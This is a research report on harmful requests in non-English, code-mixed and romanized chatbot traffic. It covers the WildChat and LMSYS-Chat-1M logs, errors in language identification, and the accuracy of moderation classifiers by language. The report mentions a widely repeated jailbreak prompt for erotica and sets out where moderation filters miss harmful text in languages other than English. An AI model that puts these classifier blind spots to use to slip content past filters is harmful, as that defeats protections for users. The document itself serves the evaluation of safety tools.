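# Non-English, code-mixed and transliterated harmful requests in real chatbot traffic

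## What public chatbot logs contain

People write to chatbots in dozens of languages. Some mix two languages in one message, and some type a language such as Hindi in Latin letters instead of its own script. A small share of these messages ask for something harmful, such as hateful text, help with violence or sexual content that the provider forbids. Developers train chatbots to refuse such requests, and many add a moderation classifier, a second model that labels text as harmful or harmless, often by category. Researchers test these protections by sending a chatbot the prompts in a red-team set, a collection of harmful requests written or generated for testing.

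*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models, all published by December 2024. Of these, 113 contain only English and ten contain only Chinese. Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French have one dataset each. The other 16 combine English with other languages, and the one with the most languages covers 106 through machine translation from English. Very few of the 144 consist of natural conversations between people and a chatbot. About half are hand-written, mostly by the researchers who published them.

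Chat logs, which are stored collections of real conversations between users and a chatbot, are needed to find out what safety tests written mostly in English miss. Writing test prompts in more languages is not enough, because a tester's idea of a harmful request in Russian or Yoruba may look nothing like what a speaker of that language types. The user messages in chat logs are naturally occurring prompts, meaning that people sent them for their own purposes. Researchers usually count logs in turns, where one turn is a user message and the chatbot's reply. A user-turn rate is calculated from the user messages alone. Companies keep nearly all chat logs private. Two large collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, are public, and most of what people outside the companies know about harmful requests in languages other than English comes from them.

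### How researchers collected the two logs

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) collected conversations from two chatbots on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. One ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other on GPT-4. Anyone could use them free of charge and without an account in exchange for agreeing to a page of terms on data collection and then, in a pop-up window, to the publication and sharing of their data. The first large release covers April 9, 2023 to the end of April 2024.

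The servers received one turn at a time, each with the earlier conversation attached. To rebuild whole conversations, the team matched that history with users' IP addresses and browser details, and relaxed the IP match where a user's address seemed to change partway through. They held back 14,743 conversations for a benchmark and released 1,039,785, from 204,736 IP addresses, though the paper's statistics section gives 1,009,245. Before release, they ran software that looks for names, phone numbers and other personal details in ten languages, and replaced each IP address with a scrambled code. Almost half of the turns are not in English.

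Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected the million conversations in *LMSYS-Chat-1M* from a website for comparing models. The conversations date from April to August 2023, involve 25 models and come from 210,479 IP addresses. Visitors could chat with one model, send the same message to two anonymous models in a "battle", or choose two models and see their answers side by side. The site was free and needed no registration, and visitors consented by accepting its terms of use. Nearly half of the conversations (490,712) are with Vicuna-13B, an open model that was the site's default. This matters little for research on requests but a good deal for research on replies, because Vicuna had little or no safety training.

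### Which releases still hold the flagged conversations

The WildChat team kept its chatbots running and later published a much larger collection. According to its dataset card on Hugging Face, *WildChat-4.8M-Full* (2025), the full version has 4,743,336 conversations and runs to the end of July 2025. More than half are with GPT-4o, and 122,921 are with the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini. To get access to this version, applicants must explain in detail why they need toxic data, and a phrase like "for research purposes" is not enough.

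Anyone can download the other version, WildChat-4.8M, but the team removed from it every conversation in which OpenAI's Moderation tool or the open-source classifier Detoxify flagged at least one message or reply. The open version contains about 3.2 million conversations, according to counts in *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026), so the filter would have removed about 1.5 million, roughly a third of the full version.

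| Release | Period | Conversations | Flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, as in the 2024 paper | April 2023 to April 2024 | 1,039,785 | Present |
| WildChat-4.8M-Full (gated) | April 2023 to July 2025 | 4,743,336 | Present, except "sexual/minors" |
| WildChat-4.8M (open) | April 2023 to July 2025 | about 3.2 million | Absent |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | April to August 2023 | 1,000,000 | Present |

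Researchers therefore cannot use the open version to measure how often users make harmful requests. Any harmful Vietnamese requests they find in it, for example, are ones that both classifiers missed. A low count could mean that Vietnamese speakers make few harmful requests or that the classifiers work well on Vietnamese, while a high count might only mean that the classifiers work poorly on it.

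Even the full version is incomplete. The team deleted every conversation that OpenAI's classifier flagged as "sexual/minors", which removed 60,854 of the 4,804,190 conversations. Researchers therefore can't use the public data to study that category in any language, and any mistakes the classifier makes outside English affected which conversations were deleted.

Zheng and colleagues tried to remove conversations with personal information but deliberately kept the unsafe ones, and they attached the output of OpenAI's classifier to each message. The classifier flagged at least one message in 54,427 conversations, about 5%. They expected the true amount of harmful content to be higher because they had found many harmful conversations that the classifier missed.

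### Who wrote the messages

Neither log is a representative sample of the public. Zhao and colleagues think most WildChat users had some connection to IT, because the chatbots were hosted on a developers' site. They also mention that links to the service circulated on several Reddit forums. Zheng and colleagues describe their visitors as mostly hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models.

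The chatbots' technical audience did not always ask technical questions. Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, which hosts WildChat, warns on the project's page that the data tilts towards coding. But in the WildChat paper's sample of English conversations, 61.9% of opening prompts asked for help with writing, often creative writing, and 6.7% concerned code. Coding and software are the most common topics in LMSYS-Chat-1M. *WildVis* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) mapped the topics of both logs and found a cluster of requests for image-generator prompts in WildChat and a cluster of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

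Anonymity is probably the larger worry for a study of harm. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a chatbot without accounts attracts people who want conversations they would avoid on a service that identifies them. OpenAI's classifier flagged 6.05% of user turns in WildChat and 3.08% in LMSYS-Chat-1M, though the second figure comes from a sample of only 1,000 examples. Anonymity is unlikely to explain the difference, since people used both sites without registering, but it could have raised both rates above those of a chatbot with logins.

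Users who are testing the models are a separate problem, especially in LMSYS-Chat-1M. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) audited the dataset's 777,453 English conversations and treated them as evaluation sessions, in which users probe and compare models. The classifier flagged 4.03% of opening messages and 3.25% of later ones, which is consistent with users arriving with something to test. Of the flagged turns, 37.4% are exact copies of an earlier flagged turn.

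The share of users' opening messages with harassing or hateful content also varied by model, from 0.20% to 7.03%. Zeng and colleagues attribute most of this difference to the kind of user each model attracts, but they cannot be sure because the released data does not distinguish anonymous battles from direct chats. They warn against treating any of their rates as typical of everyday chatbot use.

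A few very active users shape the totals in WildChat. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) classified 573,453 English conversations from a copy of the first large release that still includes flagged conversations. Some form of fiction was requested in 34% of them, and 2% of the users who asked for fiction produced over 80% of those conversations. When the researchers counted only one conversation per user, the share of fiction fell to 7.1%. Of the 94,870 English conversations that classifiers labelled toxic, 67,744 (71%) were requests for fiction, including roleplay, and these may have come from a small number of people. The study covered only English, but a language with fewer conversations in the log would be more exposed to the same effect, since one persistent user could supply most of its flagged messages.

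Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat with a mainstream product, Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They sampled about 12,000 Copilot users from 2024, all on the English-language interface, and sorted them by how many days they were active. WildChat users as a whole resembled the most active Copilot users more than the occasional ones. Among occasional users, creative writing made up 21.6% of conversations in WildChat and 3.5% in Copilot.

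Hicke and Tomlinson also found that much of the newer WildChat data consists of automated requests rather than conversation. Some users sent the free chatbot the same instructions thousands of times, each time with a different text attached. Hicke and Tomlinson counted a conversation as templated if it shared its first 500 characters with at least 99 others. By that measure, 39% of the open WildChat-4.8M is templated. One Russian template for film descriptions accounts for 33,691 conversations, and a Vietnamese one for generating questions and answers accounts for 21,045. Most of the largest templates arrive in bursts after September 2024, so they dropped everything after that date from their main analysis. Without a similar step, language counts for the whole collection will include scripts as well as people, and a single script can change the share of a mid-sized language.

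### Where the users were

WildChat records a country for each conversation, inferred from the IP address. In the 2024 release, the United States has the largest share, 21.60%, followed by Russia with 15.55% and China with 10.02%. Hong Kong has 4.62% and the United Kingdom 3.79%.

Three of those five places, Russia, China and Hong Kong, are not on OpenAI's current list of places with official access to ChatGPT, *ChatGPT Supported Countries*. Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024) reported in June 2024 that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were already off the list, and that OpenAI would tighten its blocking of developers' traffic from unsupported countries on July 9. GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* (2024) confirmed that the block on China went ahead. WildChat offered a way around these limits because visitors needed no OpenAI account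 and the service itself passed their messages on to OpenAI.

Gupta and colleagues also suggest that some users came from countries where ChatGPT is banned, but this is a guess, as nobody asked the users why they came. Still, about 30% of the 2024 release traces to Russia, China and Hong Kong, which is hard to explain if those users had easy access to ChatGPT. Since Chinese and Russian are also the log's two largest languages after English, much of its non-English traffic may come from people who lacked that access. It is unknown whether they make more or fewer harmful requests than other speakers of their languages.

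The country recorded for a conversation is a poor guide to its language. Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, detected 65 languages in the 37,845 WildChat-4.8M conversations with an Australian IP address. English made up 60.7%, Persian 11.3%, Chinese 5.7% and Yoruba 3.1%. They interpret this mix as a reflection of Australia's multilingual population. The Persian share looks too high for that alone to explain, and could also come from a few heavy users or from people elsewhere who connect through Australian servers. Whatever the cause, a researcher who assumed that the Australian conversations were in English would have mislabelled about two in five of them.

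Other ways of collecting conversations avoid some of these distortions but introduce others. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), researchers recruited active users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who exported their complete ChatGPT histories and answered questions about themselves. This provides data on users with known backgrounds in countries that are sparsely represented in the public logs, although about three quarters of the Indian and Pakistani participants were men. People who agree to share their histories with researchers may also have little in them to hide.

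*sharetrawl* (2026) collects conversations that users made public through share links. In September 2026 it held 244,484 conversations from nine platforms. It grows weekly and keeps toxic replies. Its maintainers started it partly because public logs lag behind live traffic by six to twelve months. It includes only conversations that users chose to share, and people seldom have reason to share a request they would not want others to see.

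## Deciding what language a message is in

Both logs come with language labels, and nearly everything known about their non-English traffic depends on these labels, including the finding that almost half of WildChat's turns are not in English. The two teams assigned the labels using language identification software, which takes a text and outputs the name of a language, and no person read the conversations to label them. The software rarely fails on a paragraph of ordinary German or Korean, but it does worse on a single word, a block of code or a mixture of languages, and a chat message may be any of these.

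### From characters to a single label

Most identifiers do not look words up in a dictionary. They work with short sequences of characters, because these differ between languages: "th" is common in English, "sch" in German and "ção" in Portuguese. During training, the software counts how often each sequence occurs in sample texts for each language. When a new message arrives, it cuts the message into sequences, looks up how probable each one is in each language, and adds up the logarithms of those probabilities:

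score for a language = log P(first sequence) + log P(second sequence) + … + log P(last sequence)

The language with the highest score becomes the label.

Lingua, the open-source tool behind WildChat's language labels, first determines the alphabet of the text and looks for characters that only one or a few languages use. This step alone can identify the language of a message in Greek letters. Otherwise, Lingua rules out languages that don't fit the alphabet and scores the rest on sequences of one to five characters, while most other tools use only sequences of three. In an example from the documentation with only four candidate languages, the phrase "languages are awesome" gets a probability of 0.93 for English, 0.04 for French, 0.02 for German and 0.01 for Spanish.

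By default, Lingua picks the most likely language, however narrow its lead. For example, it labels the word "prologue" as either English or French, though it is a word in both. A programmer can require a minimum lead, and texts that fall short of it then get no label. A strict setting leaves even "languages are awesome" unlabelled.

Many newer identifiers are built on fastText, a fast text classifier that also outputs a single label. As Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues (2026) explain in *OpenLID-v3*, fastText adds up learned numerical representations of a text's words and character sequences and passes the sum to a simple classifier.

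### What the two teams did

Zhao and colleagues ran lingua-py, the Python version of Lingua, on each turn in WildChat, then gave each conversation the most common label among its turns. Zheng and colleagues gave each conversation in LMSYS-Chat-1M one language tag using Polyglot, whose detector is built on Google's older CLD2.

A majority vote cancels out stray errors, but it also hides real changes of language. If someone writes three messages in English and two in Russian, the whole conversation is labeled English. Researchers often select their data by this label. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025), for example, drew its 11,429 Python conversations from those tagged as English at the conversation level in WildChat.

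Labels for single messages have the opposite weakness. *Language Identification with a Reciprocal Rank Classifier* (2021) compared them with labels for whole conversations, using samples of 50,000 customer-service chats, and found that 12% to 14% of messages got a different label on their own. The paper attributes much of this to the nature of live chat, and for better labels it recommends finding longer inputs before looking for a better classifier.

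The choice of tool matters most for rare languages. Zheng and colleagues count 154 languages in LMSYS-Chat-1M, while the WildChat paper counts 65 in the same data. The counts differ partly because the WildChat paper's tool, Lingua, supports only 75 languages, so it has no label for at least 79 of the 154. Some of the 154 are probably errors. The LMSYS paper lists 96 languages for a much smaller set of 33,000 conversations from 13,383 users, which is a lot of languages for so few people. Neither 154 nor 65 is a good estimate of how many languages people used, but both tools show that most of the traffic is in a handful of large languages.

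### Short messages

A message as short as "test" is hard to assign to a language because its only three-character sequences, "tes" and "est", occur in many languages. Creo (2024), in *An bhfuil Gaeilge agat?*, combined the two logs to compare 28 European languages and found messages like this one labelled Estonian. To avoid such errors, Creo dropped every conversation whose first message had fewer than five words, but some errors remained. The remaining conversations labelled Lithuanian contain 7 user words on average, against 89 for English, probably because many of them are not in Lithuanian.

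The documentation of Lingua from around the time of WildChat compares several tools on single words of at least five characters, on pairs of words and on whole sentences. For English, the share of texts with the correct label was:

| Tool | Single words | Word pairs | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lingua, high-accuracy mode | 55% | 89% | 99% |
| Langdetect | 23% | 59% | 99% |
| CLD2 | 12% | 55% | 100% |
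| fastText | 90% | 98% | 100% |

FastText is much weaker than Lingua on some smaller languages. In the same test, it correctly identified 7% of single Swahili words and 1% of Yoruba ones, compared with 60% and 50% for Lingua. In a chat log, Lingua mislabels some short English messages as other languages, which inflates the counts for rare languages, while fastText misses most short messages in some rare languages. Neither problem affects languages with their own script. Lingua, for example, correctly labelled all the single words tested in Korean, Thai and Greek.

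Misidentified messages can be labelled as unexpected languages. In a test on single German words, Lingua labelled 0.6% as Yoruba, more than it labelled as Polish or Spanish. This kind of error could partly explain Ma and colleagues' finding that 3.1% of WildChat's Australian conversations are in Yoruba, though someone would have to read the conversations to find out.

Dropping short messages, as Creo did, makes the language labels more reliable but also throws away real messages. If harmful requests in some language tend to be shorter or longer than harmless ones, the filter changes the measured rate of harmful requests in that language.

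### Pasted code

Programming languages borrow their vocabulary from English. If a user asks a question in Russian and pastes in a long Python script, most of the message will be words like "return", "import" and "while", and a language identifier may well label it English.

In *WildCode Revisited*, Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied the 82,843 conversations in their copy of WildChat in which the chatbot wrote code. WildChat labels 48,391 of them (58%) as English, but the researchers noticed that many of these were in other languages, especially where the text was full of short code snippets. They deleted the code and ran a second language identifier on the remaining text. It labeled only 34,478 conversations (42%) as English, a drop of 29%.

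The lower figure is not exact either. Khanmohammadi and colleagues give no error rate for the second tool, which they call "languagetect", probably the Langdetect library in the table above. Some conversations have little text left once their code is removed, and Langdetect does badly on a word or two, so some of the 13,913 may be English conversations that lost a correct label. That number is also a net change, since conversations may have moved in both directions. Still, much of the fall is probably real, because a typical conversation includes the chatbot's explanations, which give the second tool whole sentences to work on.

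The effect on the log as a whole is small. Their copy held 837,989 conversations, so even if all 13,913 had been mislabelled, the overall English share would be only 1.7 percentage points too high. The effect could be much larger in a study of requests for malware, where code is part of the subject.

Language identifiers sometimes label code as a language other than English. An identifier must choose from a fixed list of labels, so unless one of them means "not a language", it labels code, broken text and unsupported languages as one of the languages it supports. Fedorova and colleagues call a label that collects such material a "trash bin". In a large web collection labelled with OpenLID, an open fastText-based identifier, the trash bin was Ligurian, a regional language of Italy. They added a "not a language" label to the new version of OpenLID.

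*Language ID in the Wild* (Caswell, Breiner and colleagues at Google, 2020) describes the same problem in web text collected in hundreds of languages. The Ilocano collection filled up with garbled JavaScript. Half of the Oromo collection was English text that used the word "essay" at least three times, because the letter sequences in "essay" are among the most frequent in Oromo. Students often ask chatbots for essays, so an identifier with this fault would be a poor choice for chat logs.

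### Closely related languages

Some sentences are valid in two languages. "Je to obrovský problém" ("It is a huge problem") is correct in both Czech and Slovak, and better software could not determine which one the writer had in mind. *CHALIS* (Tichý and Libovický, 2026) collected 655 sentences that native speakers or advanced students of both languages accepted, and compared how four common identifiers labelled them. OpenLID labelled 91% Czech, while fastText's own identifier labelled 62% Slovak. For sentences valid in both Portuguese and Galician, GlotLID, an identifier that covers some 2,000 languages, chose Portuguese 97% of the time. A researcher who switched tools could therefore count many more Slovak messages in the same log.

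Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian are harder still. Fedorova and colleagues report that half of the text labelled Bosnian in that web collection was really Serbian. The old version of OpenLID had a label for Serbian in Cyrillic but none for Serbian in Latin letters, which many Serbs use in private and online. Fedorova and colleagues added one and tested the new version on Twitter users from the region, whose informal writing is closer to chat than most test material. The new version identified 76% of the Bosnian users but gave the Bosnian label to 23% of the others. GlotLID identified 48% and mislabelled 42% of the others. The two tools did not agree on the label for any user in the test.

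WildChat's labels have this weakness too. Even on full sentences, where it does best, Lingua recognized only 41% of those in Bosnian and 28% of those in Malay. Rates of harmful requests in these languages would be very unreliable if they were based on WildChat's labels. It would be safer to merge Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian into one group, and Malay and Indonesian into another.

People disagree about such labels as well. In *CommonLID*, a test set of web text in 109 languages, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) had volunteers label lines in languages they knew. More than one person labelled 67,625 of the lines, and 2,137 of these (3.2%) got conflicting labels. Over half of the conflicts were between kinds of Arabic, such as Egyptian Arabic and Modern Standard Arabic.

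### Romanized text

Hindi and Urdu are easy to tell apart in their own scripts, but many people type both in Latin letters, often without fixed spellings. The script then no longer distinguishes the two languages, and their character sequences largely overlap. *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* (Benton, Gutkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a word meaning "complete", which people spell "sampoorn", "samporan", "sampuran" or "sumpoorn" in either language.

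On an existing benchmark of Indian languages, the best earlier systems identified the language correctly about 99% of the time for text in the native scripts, but just over 80% of the time for romanized text in 20 of the languages. Benton and colleagues suspected the training data. Little natural romanized text was available, so earlier developers had generated it by machine, with each word always spelled the same way. Benton's team instead generated varied spellings by sampling from the eight most likely romanizations of each word. Training a simple fastText classifier on these and some romanized text from the web raised accuracy on the romanized text to 92.2%. On separate development data, the varied spellings alone raised the share of Hindi sentences recognized from 60% to 86%, and of Urdu sentences from 43% to 65%.

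The benchmark also shows how much a constructed test can overstate a system's accuracy. The system that scored 80.4% on sentences romanized by people scored 96.0% when a machine had romanized the same test set. Even the human-romanized version is easier than chat, because it consists of full sentences, many from Wikipedia, and the system only has to choose among 20 Indian languages. A real message in Latin letters could also be English, Indonesian or Turkish.

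General-purpose identifiers do far worse. Tichý and Libovický converted Bulgarian, Macedonian, Russian, Serbian and Ukrainian text into Latin letters and ran the same four tools on it. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of a language's text that a tool finds with the share of its labels that are right. Three of the tools had been almost perfect on the original text but scored 0 on every converted version. The fourth, Google's CLD3, scored 76 on Russian and 68 on Bulgarian but failed on Macedonian and Serbian. The conversions were automatic, so the results may not match how the tools handle the spellings people actually use, but the tools that scored 0 would probably do badly on those too.

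Lingua, the tool behind WildChat's language labels, cannot identify romanized Hindi. It rules out languages that don't fit a message's alphabet before it compares scores, which excludes Hindi for a message in Latin letters. Romanized Hindi in WildChat must therefore be labelled as English or another Latin-script language, or have no label. A search for conversations labelled Hindi will miss these messages, and applying a threshold or majority vote will not recover them.

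### Mixed messages and requests for another language

One label is also not enough for a message that contains two languages. A user might write a sentence with Hindi grammar and English nouns, or paste in 300 words of English and add a line in Russian asking for a summary. The second message will usually be labeled English, although the request is in Russian. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues had the same difficulty with human labels. When a line contained several languages and none was dominant, they kept one copy of it for each language.

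A correct language label can still mislead when the request and the reply are in different languages. If a user asks in English for an insulting letter in Polish, a study that labels user messages will count the exchange as English, while one that labels replies will count it as Polish. If the software is run on both together, the result may depend on which is longer. The user's message is the right text to label for a user-turn rate, but a study of the harm that reaches Polish readers would need the replies.

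### Correcting a language's share

Given these errors, it is tempting to measure how often an identifier is wrong and adjust the totals. This works well for common languages and badly for rare ones. Two rates are needed. Recall is here the share of a language's messages that get the right label. The false positive rate is the share of all other messages that get this label by mistake. The share of a log that carries the label is then:

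observed share = recall × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share)

Take a language that makes up 0.01% of a log, or 100 messages in a million. Let recall be perfect and the false positive rate 0.05%. The identifier finds all 100 messages, but it also gives the label to 0.05% of the other 999,900, which is another 500. Of the 600 messages with the label, five in every six are wrong. With the same identifier, a common language has hardly any trouble:

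| True share of the log | Correct labels per million messages | Wrong labels per million messages | Share of labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 450 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 495 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 500 | 33% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 500 | 83% |

A false positive rate of 0.05% is lower than the average for any of the seven tools that Ortiz Suarez and colleagues tested on 76 languages that all of them support. The averages ranged from 0.1% for GlotLID to 1.4% for CLD3. CLD2, the basis of Polyglot, had a rate of 0.2%, at which about 95% of the labels in the last row would be wrong. On a smaller sample, GPT-5, a general chatbot model from 2025, had a rate of 0.22% compared with GlotLID's 0.13%, though newer models may do better.

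Caswell and colleagues' language identifiers had a median F1 of about 97 on test data with equal amounts of each language. But for many of the rarer languages, only around 5% of the web text they then collected was in the right language. The share of labels that are right depends on how common the language is, so a score from a balanced test does not apply to a chatbot log. This is why Fedorova and colleagues prefer to compare tools by recall and false positive rate.

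Solving the equation for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (observed share − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

In the example, 0.06% of the messages have the label. Subtracting the false positive rate of 0.05% and dividing by 0.9995 gives the true share, 0.01%. In practice, nobody knows the false positive rate exactly. A researcher who checks 10,000 messages in other languages by hand would expect five errors, but could easily find two or nine. Two errors would suggest a false positive rate of 0.02% and a true share of 0.04%, which is four times too high. Nine would suggest a rate of 0.09% and a true share below zero. For a language with an observed share of 5% and a recall of 95%, the same two results give true shares of 5.24% and 5.17%, which hardly differ. The correction is only useful when the observed share is well above the false positive rate.

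The formula also breaks down when recall is close to zero. Three of the four tools that Tichý and Libovický tested found no romanized Russian. If an identifier never outputs a label, the observed share is zero whether the log contains ten messages that should get it or ten thousand, so the formula can't estimate the true share.

Reusing a false positive rate from a published test is also risky because, as Caswell and colleagues point out, the rate depends on which other languages are in the data. If an identifier labels 0.08% of English messages and 0.01% of Chinese messages as Estonian, its false positive rate will be 0.08% in an all-English log and 0.045% in one that is half English and half Chinese. Reusing the rates for each pair of languages is safer if the messages are similar. Rates measured on news sentences will not apply to a log full of greetings and code.

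For a rare language, reading the messages that got the label is usually better. If one in six of the 600 labelled messages is really in the language, the identifier has found about 100. A speaker of the language who read 300 of the 600 could estimate that count to within about a quarter, which is far more precise than the correction formula. Dividing the count by recall gives an estimate of the total, but recall is hard to measure because it requires searching the rest of the log for messages the identifier missed.

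Wrong labels affect the measured rate of harmful requests as well as the number of messages. If 12% of the real Estonian messages in the example are harmful and the mislabelled English ones are all harmless greetings, Estonian will appear to have a rate of 2%. If instead 12% of the mislabelled English messages are harmful and all the Estonian ones are harmless, the apparent rate will be 10%, even though every harmful request was written in English.

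## Deciding whether a request is harmful when it is not in English

To calculate what share of the Russian messages in a log are harmful, a researcher needs labels for both language and harm. The WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M teams assigned both with software, using moderation classifiers to label harm. Most figures for harmful traffic in these logs are flag rates, the share of messages that a classifier marks as harmful. Missing harmful messages lowers the flag rate, and flagging harmless ones raises it. Both errors can be more common in some languages than in others.

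### Three meanings of "toxic"

Papers on the logs usually call flagged messages "toxic", but the word covers three different things. The first is offensive wording, such as insults, slurs and swearing, whatever the user is asking for. A person who swears about a broken spreadsheet while asking for help with it has made a harmless request. The second is sexual content, often fiction or roleplay, which a provider may forbid even if nobody could use it to hurt anyone. The third is a request for help with harm, such as fraud, malware or a weapon, even if it is politely worded.

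Detoxify, the open-source classifier used for WildChat, mainly detects the first two. It scores a text for insults, obscenity, threats, attacks on identity, sexually explicit material and severe toxicity. OpenAI's Moderation tool, which both teams used, had five broad categories at the time: harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. It had no category for advice on committing crimes until September 2024, when OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) introduced one called "illicit", with shoplifting instructions as an example.

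A polite request for help with tax fraud, in any language, fits none of the categories used to label LMSYS-Chat-1M or the 2024 release of WildChat. Anyone who wants to count such requests has to classify the messages again.

### How the two teams made the labels

Zhao and colleagues ran both classifiers on every user message and every reply in WildChat. Detoxify gives scores from 0 to 1, and after some initial experiments they treated 0.1 as the threshold for toxicity. Moderation supplies its own yes-or-no flags. The two tools flagged these shares of the log:

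| | Detoxify | OpenAI Moderation | Either | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User turns | 8.12% | 6.05% | 10.46% | 3.73% |
| Chatbot turns | 3.91% | 5.18% | 6.58% | 2.50% |

Moderation flagged 46% of the user turns that Detoxify flagged. Such disagreement is normal. In *sharetrawl*, the collection of publicly shared chats, Detoxify flags 1.69% of turns at a threshold of 0.5, OpenAI's newer model flags 2.79%, and a small version of Meta's Llama Guard 3 filter flags 4.80% at a threshold of 0.9. OpenAI's model scored fewer turns than the other two, which may explain some of the difference.

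Zhao and colleagues also report that 88.51% of the user turns flagged by Moderation are sexual. This figure comes from an earlier paper on 652,139 conversations, *(InThe)WildChat*, by Zhao, Ren and colleagues. In that paper, Moderation flagged 6.70% of user turns overall and 5.93% as sexual, which gives 88.5%. The later paper lowers the total to 6.05% but repeats the 88.51% and all the category figures. Dividing 5.93 by the new total would give 98%, so the exact share in the larger release is unclear. Sexual content is by far the largest category either way, with violence and harassment next at 0.79% and 0.70% of user turns. Some of the sexual content is copied text. One jailbreak prompt (a text meant to get a chatbot to ignore its restrictions) for erotica appears 3,903 times, from only 211 IP addresses.

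The mix in LMSYS-Chat-1M is broader. Of its 54,427 flagged conversations, 62% have a sexual flag, 39% harassment, 17% violence, 7% hate and 2% self-harm. A conversation can have several flags, and it can be flagged for the chatbot's replies as well as the user's requests.

Zheng and colleagues suspected that Moderation had low recall, the share of harmful messages that a classifier catches. They deliberately built a test of 110 messages around toxic ones that one version had missed, then ran the next version on it. That version scored 0.36 out of 1, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4. Because of how they chose the messages, the score doesn't estimate recall, but it does show that the updated version still missed many of the messages the earlier one had missed.

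### Which languages Detoxify covers

Detoxify is a package of three models, called "original", "unbiased" and "multilingual". Unitary, the company that made it, says in its post *How well can we detoxify comments online?* that the multilingual model was trained on English, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Turkish and Russian and should only be tested on those languages. Zhao and colleagues do not name the model they used. It was probably "unbiased" or "multilingual", because their results include a score for sexually explicit text, which Unitary does not list among the types of toxicity in the original model's training data.

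If WildChat used the multilingual model, at least 14.7% of its turns, those in Chinese and German, are in languages outside the model's training. If it used the unbiased model, which was trained on English comments, the figure is 47%. The multilingual model may still recognize some Chinese insults, because Unitary built it on XLM-RoBERTa, a language model already trained on text in 100 languages. But that doesn't show that it catches Chinese insults as often as English ones.

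A single word can also change Detoxify's score sharply. In Unitary's example, "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" gets a toxicity score of 99.70%, and the same sentence without "stupid" gets 0.05%. At a threshold as low as 0.1, one rude word can be enough to flag a message. A classifier like this will find fewer toxic messages in a language whose rude words it never learned, even if people are equally rude in it.

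### What OpenAI has published about its classifier

OpenAI has published little about accuracy by language, and mostly to compare its 2024 model with the one before it. In the 2024 announcement, OpenAI described the old model's support for languages other than English as "limited". On an internal test in 40 languages, the new model did 42% better overall and improved in 98% of the languages. The largest gains were in Telugu (6.4 times), Bengali (5.6 times) and Marathi (4.6 times).

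OpenAI measured performance with AUPRC, which summarizes how well a classifier separates harmful from harmless texts across all thresholds and has a maximum of 1. The new model's score in Telugu was 6.4 times the old one's, so the old score was at most 1 ÷ 6.4, or about 0.16. Likewise, the old score was at most 0.18 in Bengali and 0.22 in Marathi. The old model may have scored better on ordinary messages, since the test was designed to be hard, but this older generation of the tool produced the labels in both logs.

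OpenAI also lists ten languages in which the new model beats the old model's English score. The list includes Chinese, French, Spanish and German, but not Japanese, Korean, Arabic or Russian, the third most common language in WildChat.

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (June 2026) still covers the model from September 2024. It reports accuracy by type of harm, from 0.950 for sexual content to 0.637 for threatening harassment, with 0.747 for illicit advice, but not by language. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, which covers its newer open filter, includes a multilingual test, but that test measures general knowledge in 14 languages rather than the ability to classify content.

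### Outside tests of the filters

Independent researchers have published scores in several languages. Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *PolyGuard*, compared OpenAI's 2024 model with other filters and with their own, using F1, which here combines recall with precision, the share of a filter's flags that are right:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A filter needs both high precision and high recall to get a high F1 score. If it catches 40 of 100 harmful messages and never flags a harmless one, its precision is 100% and its recall is 40%, so its F1 is 57 out of 100.

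Two of the tests, MultiJail and XSafety, consist of prompts that exist both in English and in translation. The filters' F1 scores were:

| Filter | MultiJail, English | MultiJail, other languages | XSafety, English | XSafety, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation (2024 model) | 82.59 | 66.94 | 58.02 | 22.48 |
| Google Moderation | 83.14 | 80.85 | 50.44 | 41.84 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 79.92 | 78.14 | 60.84 | 25.70 |
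| MD Judge | 91.21 | 38.47 | 69.00 | 17.22 |
| PolyGuard (largest gain over rivals on MultiJail) | 93.93 | 86.44 | 72.07 | 35.33 |

If OpenAI's filter made no false flags on these prompts, its recall would be 70% in English and 50% in other languages on MultiJail, and 41% and 13% on XSafety. Any false flags would make the true recall somewhat higher. The size of the drop depends on the test. Llama Guard 3's score fell by less than two points on MultiJail but by more than half on XSafety. Kumar and colleagues suggest that Google's filter outscored theirs on XSafety because the prompts are short, and short messages are common in chat.

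Some prompts in the two sets are innocuous, so GPT-4o labeled which ones count as harmful. The scores therefore measure agreement with another model, and they are not direct evidence about messages people typed for their own purposes.

Kumar and colleagues also measured recall on texts that people wrote in their own languages, mostly online comments. OpenAI's filter caught 99.8% of the toxic texts in a Portuguese set, 41.6% in a Ukrainian one and 34.0% in a Thai one. On two English sets it caught 54.2% and 86.8%. The sets define toxicity differently, so these numbers are not a ranking of the languages, but they show that a single figure for "non-English" can hide very large differences.

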